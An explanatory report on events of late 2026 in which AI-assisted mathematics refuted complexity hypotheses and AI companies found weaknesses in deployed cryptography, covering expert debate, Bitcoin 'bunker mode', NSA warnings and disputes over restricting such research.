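The savings are tiny, even if the constant factors in the running times are ignored:

| Size of the input (n) | Saving for 3SUM | Saving for shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
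| A thousand | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| A billion | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 10³⁷⁶ | 50% | 35% |

For a list of a billion numbers, the old method needs about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take 32 years at a billion steps a second. The new exponent would save six months. But the new method is more complicated, and the extra work in each step would almost certainly add up to more than six months.

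Neither problem is used to encrypt anyone's messages. If the best attack on a cipher took 2^128 steps and someone cut its exponent in the same proportion as for 3SUM, the attack would take about 2^127.95 steps, a reduction of less than 4%.

### Why the fall of these hypotheses mattered

The hypotheses mattered because many other problems were connected to them, including questions in geometry and the comparison of tree-like structures such as folded RNA molecules. Researchers had shown that a faster method for any of these problems would also give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest paths. When people failed to speed up one of them, they could point to this connection as the likely reason.

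This evidence became much weaker on 5 October. When a fast method for another problem would yield one for 3SUM, researchers can use that connection to look for a fast 3SUM method as well as to argue that the other problem has none. The refutation used known connections to turn a new method for a problem about triangles in networks into faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. Many people had considered the triangle problem one of the most reliably hard in the area. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say the hypotheses "were made to be tested" and call the result a great success for their field, since its connections now speed up many problems at once.

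They also mention that they had tried similar approaches with other ingredients and failed. This matters to cryptographers because people had treated decades of failure as evidence that no faster method existed, but two experts had been pursuing the right general approach and had not found the combination that worked.

The case for the 3SUM conjecture had always been weaker than the case for P and NP being different, as Bill Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which includes notes he wrote two years earlier. He did not count the many failed attempts at each question as mathematical evidence. He had a better reason to think NP-hard problems have no fast method, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for everything in NP. A fast method for 3SUM would speed up only the limited group of problems tied to it.

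By Gasarch's test, factoring looks more like 3SUM than like an NP-hard problem. A fast factoring method would break RSA, but it would not be expected to solve everything in NP, so its consequences are no reason to think it impossible. The remaining evidence against such a method is a long record of failed attempts. The people who made those attempts had strong reasons to succeed, but this is the same kind of evidence as for 3SUM.

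Encryption has a much wider margin for error than the 3SUM hypothesis, a claim so precise that a change in the fourth decimal place of the exponent refuted it. Gasarch suggests replacing that hypothesis with the weaker claim that nobody can get the exponent below 1.5, "at least until AI gives" a method that does. A small improvement in an attack on encryption only means using slightly longer keys. Breaking a system outright would take an enormous improvement, which the October refutations do not provide.

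### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved three weeks later. It concerns 3SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules, each of which involves up to three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off". The question is whether some setting of the switches obeys all the rules. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method for solving this puzzle takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that dozens of other problems are hard.

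OpenAI published a refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof, followed within hours. Both give subexponential running times, meaning that they eventually fall below 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0. OpenAI's result also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis that supported claims about many everyday problems. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that computer scientists need lower bounds that don't rest on any hypothesis, which public-key cryptography does not have.

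In theory this is a much larger change than a saving of 2%, but in practice it is smaller. OpenAI's paper gave no constants, so Dias and Lima (2026) worked some out in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. If the main constant were 3, the general method would be faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They then traced the actual constants for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. For these puzzles, the proof guarantees a gain only when the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. They conclude that nobody could ever write down a puzzle that large.

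Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result gives nothing new for Subset Sum, because translating that problem into 3SAT adds too many switches. For the same reason, he says, it does not give subexponential methods for all of NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he also predicts that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs people already use to solve such puzzles. "Optiland" is his name for a future in which AI delivers most of the benefits of P being equal to NP while cryptography survives. He thinks that future is getting closer, and the only use he names that would still require P to equal NP is codebreaking.

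### From 3SAT to elliptic curves

Some researchers extended the refutation to a problem that encryption relies on. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that a group from Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, posted a preprint in late October on discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. The preprint gives a subexponential method for computing them on an ordinary computer. A preprint by Kaarelson reached a similar conclusion. On 24 November Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren posted a version that makes no random choices, and people on social media announced that elliptic-curve signatures were broken.

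Satoru Kanno, chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect, read the whole November paper. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, he applied the paper's procedure to the curve P-256 and found that a single stage would take far more computation than the entire standard attack. He saw no reason to revise the usual estimate of about 2¹²⁸ steps, though he did not rule out that someone might find a faster way to carry out that stage. He also could not confirm from public information that Lean had checked every theorem in the paper, as its authors state.

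Subexponential methods for factoring have existed for decades, and RSA has stayed in use because people adopted longer keys. A 3,072-bit RSA key now gives about the same protection as a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter because cryptographers have believed that no comparable method exists for well-chosen curves. If the new preprints are right, that belief is false for sufficiently large curves, but the preprints do not show that it is false at the sizes in use.

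Kanno's conclusion covers only the published papers, as they stood on 30 November. A few days later, the US National Security Agency announced "recent discoveries". According to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026), these affect elliptic-curve cryptography but not RSA.

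## Did the release give reason to fear for public-key encryption?

The people who feared for encryption in October were worried about the model that wrote the manuscripts, and had not found an attack in the manuscripts themselves. Fortune's column on the release called the model "a new species of mathematical super-genius" that might find flaws in the algorithms protecting passwords and email. It also quoted an expert at Johns Hopkins University as saying, "We might lose public key cryptography."

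Roberts, who wrote the column, did not name the expert. It was probably Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins. Stone (2026), in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, relays a report by the news site The Block that Green shared the concerns of Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Drake had given the loudest warning. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that some of the world's leading cryptographers were also concerned about what further progress in AI mathematics might uncover.

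### The argument from ability

These warnings share an argument, which has four steps:

1. Public-key encryption relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. The main evidence that they are hard is that capable people have failed to solve them.
2. AI now solves many problems that capable people had failed to solve.
3. Human failure is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is hard than it used to be.
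4. So everyone should be less confident that public-key encryption is secure.

The essay in AI Frontiers made a version of this argument on 9 September, when the only examples available were the Navier–Stokes proof, the ten August results and a few others. The October release added hundreds of examples to the argument's second step.

The first step is sound, and people may have studied the underlying problems less than it seems. According to the essay, the main online archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. Green had made the same point in July on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He thought too few people had analysed the problems behind public-key systems, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

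However, not all attempts to find attacks are published. Intelligence agencies also look for them, and Green mentions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) did substantial private testing of AES, the standard secret-key cipher. Outsiders can't count an agency's silence as evidence of security, because an agency that had found an attack might also have said nothing.

### From proving theorems to breaking codes

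Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase and a professor at Bar-Ilan University, disputed the inference from the second step to the remaining ones. *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (Torpey, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "no evidence whatsoever" of a coming break in elliptic-curve cryptography. He argued that a model's ability to prove theorems does not show that the problems people assume to be hard are easy.

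He is right that resolving conjectures and breaking encryption are different tasks. A model can succeed on a conjecture by proving or disproving it, but an attacker succeeds only if a fast method of breaking the encryption exists. Finding one marked box among a million takes about half a million openings on average, however clever the searcher is. If factoring large numbers is hard in this way, a perfect mathematician with an ordinary computer would fail at it just as people have. The model's success rate of about 9% on OpenAI's 4,000 problems is therefore no guide to its chance of breaking RSA.

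But theorem-proving is still relevant. With an AI model's help, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses on 5 October, three days before Lindell wrote. Their result shows that decades of human effort can miss a method that exists, which is all the third step requires.

Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody firm AnchorWatch and is not a cryptographer, asked which part of the mathematics was weakening. That is a fair question for anyone predicting a break within months, but the lack of an answer is only mildly reassuring, because an attack can come without a visible breakthrough. Green was struck that the attack Anthropic's model had found in July on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, used only well-known tools, which the model had applied more thoroughly than anyone else had.

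The essay gives three reasons why codebreaking might suit AI especially well:

- **Checking is easy.** An attack either recovers the key or it does not. AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, so they can use this as a training signal.
- **The difficulty is adjustable.** Researchers can weaken a cipher until a model has some chance of breaking it, then make each new version slightly harder.
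- **Models don't get bored.** They can follow every lead, including the dull ones that a person would skip.

Green agrees with the first point, but only for attacks that someone can run from start to finish. Many advances in codebreaking are only calculations showing that an attack too slow to run could be made slightly faster. Experts have to check those calculations by hand, or at least check that a Lean version states the right theorem. The training method also has a limit, because a model that has learned to break weakened ciphers will still earn no reward on a full-strength cipher if no fast attack exists.

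### What a failed attack would be worth

The fourth step is true only until someone tries the stronger solver on encryption. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 200 encryption systems, of which half have a fast attack that somebody could find and half have none. People spend decades trying to break them all and discard every system they break.

| Who has tried | Breakable systems left | Truly hard systems | Chance that a surviving system is breakable |
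|---|---|---|---|
| People, if they find 80 of the 100 attacks | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| People, if they find only 50 of the attacks | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| People who find 50, then an AI that finds 45 of the other 50 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

To put the argument from ability in numbers, suppose everyone believed that people find 80% of attacks, and AI's successes then suggest that the figure is more like 50%. The risk for a system that has survived human attacks rises from 17% to 33%, although the system hasn't changed. If the AI then attacks the same systems, it breaks 45 of them, and the risk for each of the rest falls to 5%, far below the 17% people believed at the start.

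The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A failed attack is strong evidence of security only if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a breakable system. An AI that found just 10 of the 50 remaining attacks would leave 40 breakable systems, and the risk would still be 29%. Nobody has measured what share of such attacks any current model would find.

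Green argued in July that such testing had come at the right moment. Engineers are replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum methods, and standards bodies are still evaluating some of the candidates. An attack on a candidate like HAWK does the public almost no harm, because nobody depends on it yet. If the other candidates survive, people can trust them more. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems at once, which would leave nothing secure to move to.

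His argument is convincing for systems still under evaluation, but it is less reassuring about RSA and elliptic curves. These will stay in use for years during the changeover, so an attack on them could do harm as soon as someone found it. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, took a position close to Green's in December, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing strengthens the field.

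A real update of this kind came on 30 November, when Anthropic published theoretical results about lattices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the company as saying it had tried and failed to extend its main result into a practical threat. Anthropic still considered the two lattice standards in question among the strongest public-key methods available. But its experiments had made it less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep keys short, and more confident in unstructured ones.

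### When nobody publishes the attempts

The example also assumes that everyone learns the result of the AI's attack. In October, outsiders did not know whether any of the problems OpenAI had given its model were attacks on encryption. Drake noticed how little the release contained about cryptography and took this as a sign that the US government had stepped in. He said he had seen the government censor academic work on quantum codebreaking, and he called "backroom interventionism" his "base case".

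Whether a company's silence is worrying depends on what it would do with each result. In the example where people found half of the attacks, 150 systems survived. Suppose a company quietly tests half of those systems.

| What the company publishes | Risk for a system about which it has published nothing |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 33%, as before |
| Every result | 33%, since the company has not tested the system |
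| Its failures, but not its successes | About 49% |

The last figure is higher because the company is now silent about both the 75 untested systems, 25 of which are breakable, and the 22 or 23 systems it has broken without telling anyone. An outsider who doesn't know which policy the company follows can't tell whether to worry more. If the company publishes nothing, no one learns of its failures either, which would have justified lowering the estimate to 5%.

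A gap in the release could have a less sinister explanation, such as a decision not to try. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. The instruction reduces the risk of an accidental discovery, but it also means that those researchers won't produce failed attempts that would be reassuring.

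According to Mowshowitz, Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that the AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and rumours spread after that. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

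Drake was right to suspect in October that the published results might not be the whole story, though the companies dated their discoveries only to "recent months", so they may not have had them when he wrote. Nobody has publicly shown the practical break he told people to brace for. Lindell accurately described the public evidence, but that evidence turned out to be a poor guide to what the companies would soon know.

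### Bunker mode

On 7 October Drake warned about ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature that owners of bitcoin and ether use to prove they are entitled to spend their coins. He thought it reasonable to prepare for a break before quantum computers arrive, "in the worst case in months not years". He used "break" to mean recovering a private key in about a week on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of graphics chips.

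He advised large holders to calmly start planning for "bunker mode", which relies on how Bitcoin addresses work. A new address shows only a hash of the owner's public key, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to turn back into the original. The key itself becomes visible when the owner first spends from the address. In bunker mode, holders keep their funds at addresses that have never spent anything. Whenever they have to pay someone, they move everything left to another new address.

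This would work against the break that Drake described. The network usually confirms a Bitcoin payment within about an hour, so a thief who needed a week to work out the private key would find the address empty. If an attack took only a few minutes, the thief could forge a competing payment before the network confirmed the real one, and bunker mode would protect only people who never spent their money.

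Much of the advice was old. Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, points out that in 2008 Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, recommended using a new key for each transaction, for privacy. Many people have ignored this. According to figures from the data firm Glassnode, cited by Stone, about 6.26 million bitcoin, or 31% of the supply, are at addresses with visible public keys. Around 4.33 million of those are exposed because their owners reused an address after spending from it. The problem is harder to avoid on Ethereum because users normally keep one account for everything.

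Bunker mode also depends on hashes being safer than elliptic curves. Lindell disputed that they are, saying that more hash functions than elliptic curves have been broken historically. That is true, but the best-known failures, of MD5 and SHA-1, let attackers create two inputs with the same hash. A thief here would have to recover a hidden input, which those failures did not make possible.

Green's July post gives a reason to expect hashes to hold up better. He and Bruce Schneier both think secret-key ciphers, which are similar in design to hashes, are too messy to untangle easily. Green added that AI had not yet shown the groundbreaking intuition it would need to make real progress against these ciphers. But he wrote this before the October release, and the strange new code in the Unique Games proof makes his point about intuition less reassuring.

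On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the blockchain Cardano, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's forthcoming lattice paper, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title. This did not mean the hash function had failed, because anyone can hash a list of likely titles and look for a match. Guessing a public key this way is impractical, since it is one of about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

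Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, took the risk seriously but told people not to rush, saying that botched moves between wallets had cost him more than hacks had. Drake, despite his warning, had also said that a hurried migration would do more harm than good.

### A mathematical break compared with a quantum one

Drake had spent much of the year warning about quantum computers. People have had more than thirty years to prepare for those, but a mathematical break could come with far less time to prepare.

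| | Quantum computers | A new mathematical method |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker still lacks | A large enough machine | The method, which may not exist |
| Hardware needed | Quantum computers that nobody has yet built | Possibly computers that already exist |
| Public warning | Years of reports on hardware and on how large a machine must be | Possibly none |
| Systems at risk | RSA and elliptic curves | Any public-key system, including post-quantum ones |

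People can follow the quantum threat as it approaches. In May, *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (Chua, 2026) reported that existing machines were still too small. In March, Google's quantum researchers had estimated that breaking Bitcoin's curve could take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits running for minutes, down from earlier estimates. APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026) says that many people had been working towards 2035 as the year a capable machine might exist, and that progress in 2026 brought that date forward. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports a forecast, apparently Drake's own, of a 10% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2032.

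A mathematical break can't be forecast in the same way. A count of qubits shows roughly how far engineers have to go, but a mathematician may be one idea away from an attack without knowing it, or may be looking for an attack that doesn't exist. A break can also come suddenly, as it did in 2022, when researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a post-quantum method. Other breaks are partial. The attack on HAWK roughly halved its security level in bits, and longer keys could in principle have restored it.

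Replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum methods protects against quantum computers and against any mathematical attack that works only on the older systems. It would not help if someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems that most of the new standards rely on. Many browsers therefore combine an elliptic-curve method with a lattice one when they agree on a key, so an attacker has to break both. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) saw no immediate threat in Anthropic's lattice results but thought nobody should dismiss them.

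Drake had by then widened his own warning to blockchain systems that rely on algebra in general, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). He proposed replacing ECDSA and two other parts of Ethereum's cryptography in one upgrade.

### Messages and money

Breaking public-key encryption would harm messages and money in different ways. An adversary may already have stored encrypted messages to decrypt later, and the senders can't re-encrypt those copies. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* concludes that data needing long-term secrecy should move to post-quantum encryption immediately, despite the drawbacks. a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, but this advice applies to everyone's messages and does not favour that industry.

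Blockchain funds are safe until a thief can forge a signature, and their owners can move them before then. If the threat comes from quantum computers, owners have time to wait for better post-quantum signatures and install them carefully. A sudden mathematical break would remove this advantage, because nobody would know how long they could safely wait.

Roberts notes that most financial institutions could reverse a hacker's transfers, while a blockchain treats every transaction as final. That makes digital currencies a likely first target. Lindell pointed out that someone with a general attack on public-key cryptography could also impersonate a bank's website or pass off malicious software as a genuine operating system. He added that there was no evidence of such an ability.

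The first thefts might be hard to spot. Taking a huge number of coins at once would probably destroy their value, so Roberts expects a sensible thief to steal small amounts over time. Stone quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who instead imagines a thief who empties Satoshi's wallet, bets on the price falling and then tells everyone. Roberts was encouraged that markets barely reacted to the October release. But prices reflect what traders believe, and traders knew no more than anyone else about unpublished attacks.

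Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly wrote the most prominent optimistic reply, a post titled "Against Cryptographic Doomerism". Qureshi put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%. Roberts reports no calculation or data behind the number, so it is best read as a personal judgement. Even if the estimate is right, a 5% chance of serious trouble is high for systems that hold people's savings.

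Qureshi still argued that blockchains should prepare a "cryptographic recovery mode", because hiding coins behind a hash protects them only until they are moved. Networks would add a hash-based backup signature in advance and switch it on if ECDSA were ever broken. This is more useful than bunker mode because people could keep spending. It also has little downside if the 95% turns out to be right, although each network's members would have to agree on it first.

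For messages, the AI Frontiers essay similarly recommends preparing browsers and operating systems now for the intermediaries they would need if public-key encryption failed. To stop any one intermediary from reading the traffic, the system could require, for example, three out of five providers in different countries to cooperate to construct a key. Users would have to trust that no three providers were colluding, which today's encrypted messaging apps do not require.

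## What weaknesses in cryptography has AI found?

AI models had found weaknesses in two cryptographic designs before the October release, and Anthropic published the details. AI companies later reported discoveries to the US government that are more serious because they affect systems in use. The details of those discoveries are secret.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

On 28 July, ten weeks before the release, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on the proposed post-quantum signature scheme HAWK and on a cut-down version of the secret-key cipher AES. Neither attack affected any production system.

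HAWK was a candidate for a future NIST standard. The model completed its research on HAWK in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The resulting attack roughly halves the scheme's security level in bits. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and halving the level reduces that to 2⁶⁴. A single computer doing a billion steps a second would need almost 600 years for 2⁶⁴ steps, but ten thousand such computers would need about three weeks.

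Matthew Green explained at the time why this put nobody at risk. HAWK was not in use anywhere. Falcon, a related scheme on its way to becoming a standard, relies on a different hard problem, so the attack doesn't work on it. Anthropic's code took a few hours to break a weakened version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge, and the full-size version would take far longer. But Green thought HAWK now had little chance of becoming a standard, because longer keys would take away the efficiency that was the main reason to use it.

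The AES result was much less important. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length, and cryptographers test their methods on versions with fewer rounds. The model improved a 2013 attack on a seven-round version. Even against this weaker version, an attacker would need about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations and would first have to get the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. A billion devices, each encrypting a billion messages a second, would need more than a million years to encrypt that many. Green wasn't sure that the speed-up was real, because nobody can run an attack of that size.

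### The seeds of the elliptic-curve standards

On 16 October, ten days after the release, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had solved an old puzzle about elliptic curves. The result is of historical interest and does not break any cryptography.

Everyone who uses a standard curve such as P-256 relies on the same few published numbers that define it. To show that nobody had picked those numbers by hand, the designers of the US standard adopted in 2000 started from another number, called a seed, and put it through a hash function. The NSA supplied the seeds but didn't explain where they came from.

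This led some people to suspect a backdoor, a weakness planted on purpose. Suppose the agency knew a secret attack that worked on one curve in a million. Although the hash function prevents anyone from working backwards from a weak curve to a seed, the agency could have tried a few million seeds and kept one that produced a weak curve. That seed would have looked as random as any other.

The Claude model took less than half an hour to find that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee remembered the seeds coming from one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

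A generator like this always gives the same output from the same starting time, so it leaves far fewer seeds to choose from than a free choice would. A programmer would use one to get arbitrary numbers without much thought. A backdoor is therefore much less plausible than before, though someone could still have run the program repeatedly until it produced a weak curve.

The discovery does not help an attacker, because the seeds were already public and a user's secret key does not depend on them. It also doesn't show that the curves are secure, since a curve that nobody tampered with can still have an undiscovered weakness.

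### OpenAI's instruction to its researchers

By late November, people were speculating that AI companies had cryptographic results too dangerous to publish. On 28 November, Cook (2026) gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. Two days later, The Information reported Mark Chen's instruction to keep OpenAI's AI away from problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

The report did not show that OpenAI had found anything, because a company might give such an instruction purely as a precaution. The instruction is also difficult to follow, because researchers can't always tell in advance which problems might matter to a codebreaker. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October was about a puzzle with switches and rules, yet within days other researchers had posted work extending it to elliptic curves.

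Anthropic published its lattice papers on the same day as the report, so the two stories were easy to confuse. Goldwasser explains that the new attack needs a quantum computer, and that using it against deployed systems would take resources "of astronomical proportions". The papers did not improve the known attacks that ordinary computers can run against mainstream lattice systems.

### The warning of 2 December

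On 2 December the NSA advised the owners of National Security Systems, the US government's classified and military networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that operators also received guidance to remove several methods that lack government approval, including some that many websites use.

The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*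 (Tsai, 2026).

The government had been promoting this migration for months. President Trump signed an order on it in June, and the NSA (2026) announced measures on 1 October, five days before OpenAI's release. Those measures addressed the threat from quantum computers, and the December warning also covered the threat from discoveries that AI companies had already made. Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

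Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call for faster migration. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that the price of bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement. Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. It makes sense to start before an attack is practical, because replacing an algorithm takes years and the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages.

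NIST (2026) added on 3 December that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this seemed to refer to the published lattice papers. NIST did not say whether the secret discoveries also affected the new standards.

### The joint statement of 5 December

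Three days after the government's warning, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed very little else about the discoveries.

| Question | What the companies have told the public |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models |
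| When? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |
| Where are the weaknesses? | In the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |
| Which methods do they affect? | Not disclosed |
| How much computing would an attack need? | Not disclosed |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Are they an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| Are they connected to Anthropic's lattice papers? | No |

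The companies added that the weaknesses "have always existed". A programming error usually affects one product, and its maker can fix it with an update. If the mathematics behind a method is weak, even correctly written software that uses it is weak, and people may have to replace the method or at least lengthen its keys. According to the statement, the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses.

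Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than in several years as planned, with critical systems done earlier. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. The new deadlines suggest the companies still consider waiting several years too risky.

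Outsiders have tried to work out the missing details from the wording of the NSA's guidance and from remarks by unnamed sources. No official statement confirms Wang's claim that the discoveries affect elliptic curves but not RSA. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing. He told people to assume that anything using either method needs replacing, which is sensible advice for anyone planning a migration but doesn't reveal which method has the weakness.

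### The reported pause

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) account of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work left to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

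Reuters reported on 6 December that Google had paused such work as well. Its two anonymous sources dated Google's standstill to November, and one of them dated Anthropic's to October. The NSA had also shared proposed rules with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking results.
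- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and denied that it was slowing AI.

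The evidence for some kind of pause is fairly good, because several news organisations reported one, citing their own sources. It is less clear whether the NSA made a request that the companies could have refused. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm a pause, but he described who sees what in this research as a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make".

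### Restriction or research?

Altman argued for government control on the grounds that encryption is a special case and codebreaking a "huge national security issue". The nature of the weaknesses partly supports this. Researchers who find a bug in a web browser usually give the maker a few months to fix it before publishing. Replacing a cryptographic method throughout the world's software takes far longer, so early publication could leave many people exposed for years. It is also arguable that the research itself should be limited, since someone could steal any new attack that is kept secret.

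Shafi Goldwasser accepts much of this. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she distinguishes caution about publishing discoveries from slowing down discovery itself. She argues that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that mathematical discoveries are unlikely to stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

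In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser and wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry representatives and independent experts said controls on research would harm national security. Christopher Soghoian expects such controls to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually gave up.

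One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that also holds for cryptography, Chinese researchers could repeat a December discovery by early March, before the end of the period Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for replacing their own systems. Keeping an attack secret for those three months would help defenders, but stopping the research for that long would use up the lead without defenders learning which other methods they need to replace. The case for withholding details is therefore much stronger than the case for a general pause.

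Security clearances would also cause problems because AI companies employ experts from many countries, and some cryptographers who aren't American could lose access to their own results if the government classified them.

Soghoian also objects to the NSA's role. The agency protects American communications, but it also breaks codes to spy on other countries, so it may want to use a weakness that everyone else needs to fix. Seeing new results first would make this conflict worse. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the companies reported. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on cryptography, and wants outside cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them. He worries that people who don't know what is wrong will rush to replace everything at once, which costs more than a planned migration and can take down important systems.

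### What this means for the October warnings

The December statements show that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, as Justin Drake and others feared in October. They do not confirm Drake's worst case, in which someone could recover the secret key to a bitcoin wallet within months. The companies and the government say only that there is no immediate threat, or no immediate and widespread one, without giving the cost of an attack or estimating how quickly that cost might fall.

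A Reuters source said Anthropic stopped its cryptography research in October. If that is right, somebody was already worried that month, but the halt could have come before or after Drake's warning on 7 October. The halt doesn't show that Drake was right to suspect the government of influencing OpenAI's choice of manuscripts.

The connection with the October proofs is just as uncertain. The companies found the weaknesses with "unreleased models", which may or may not include the model behind the 722 manuscripts. Outsiders don't know how many systems the models tried and failed to break, so they can't calculate how often an AI that proves hard theorems also breaks codes.
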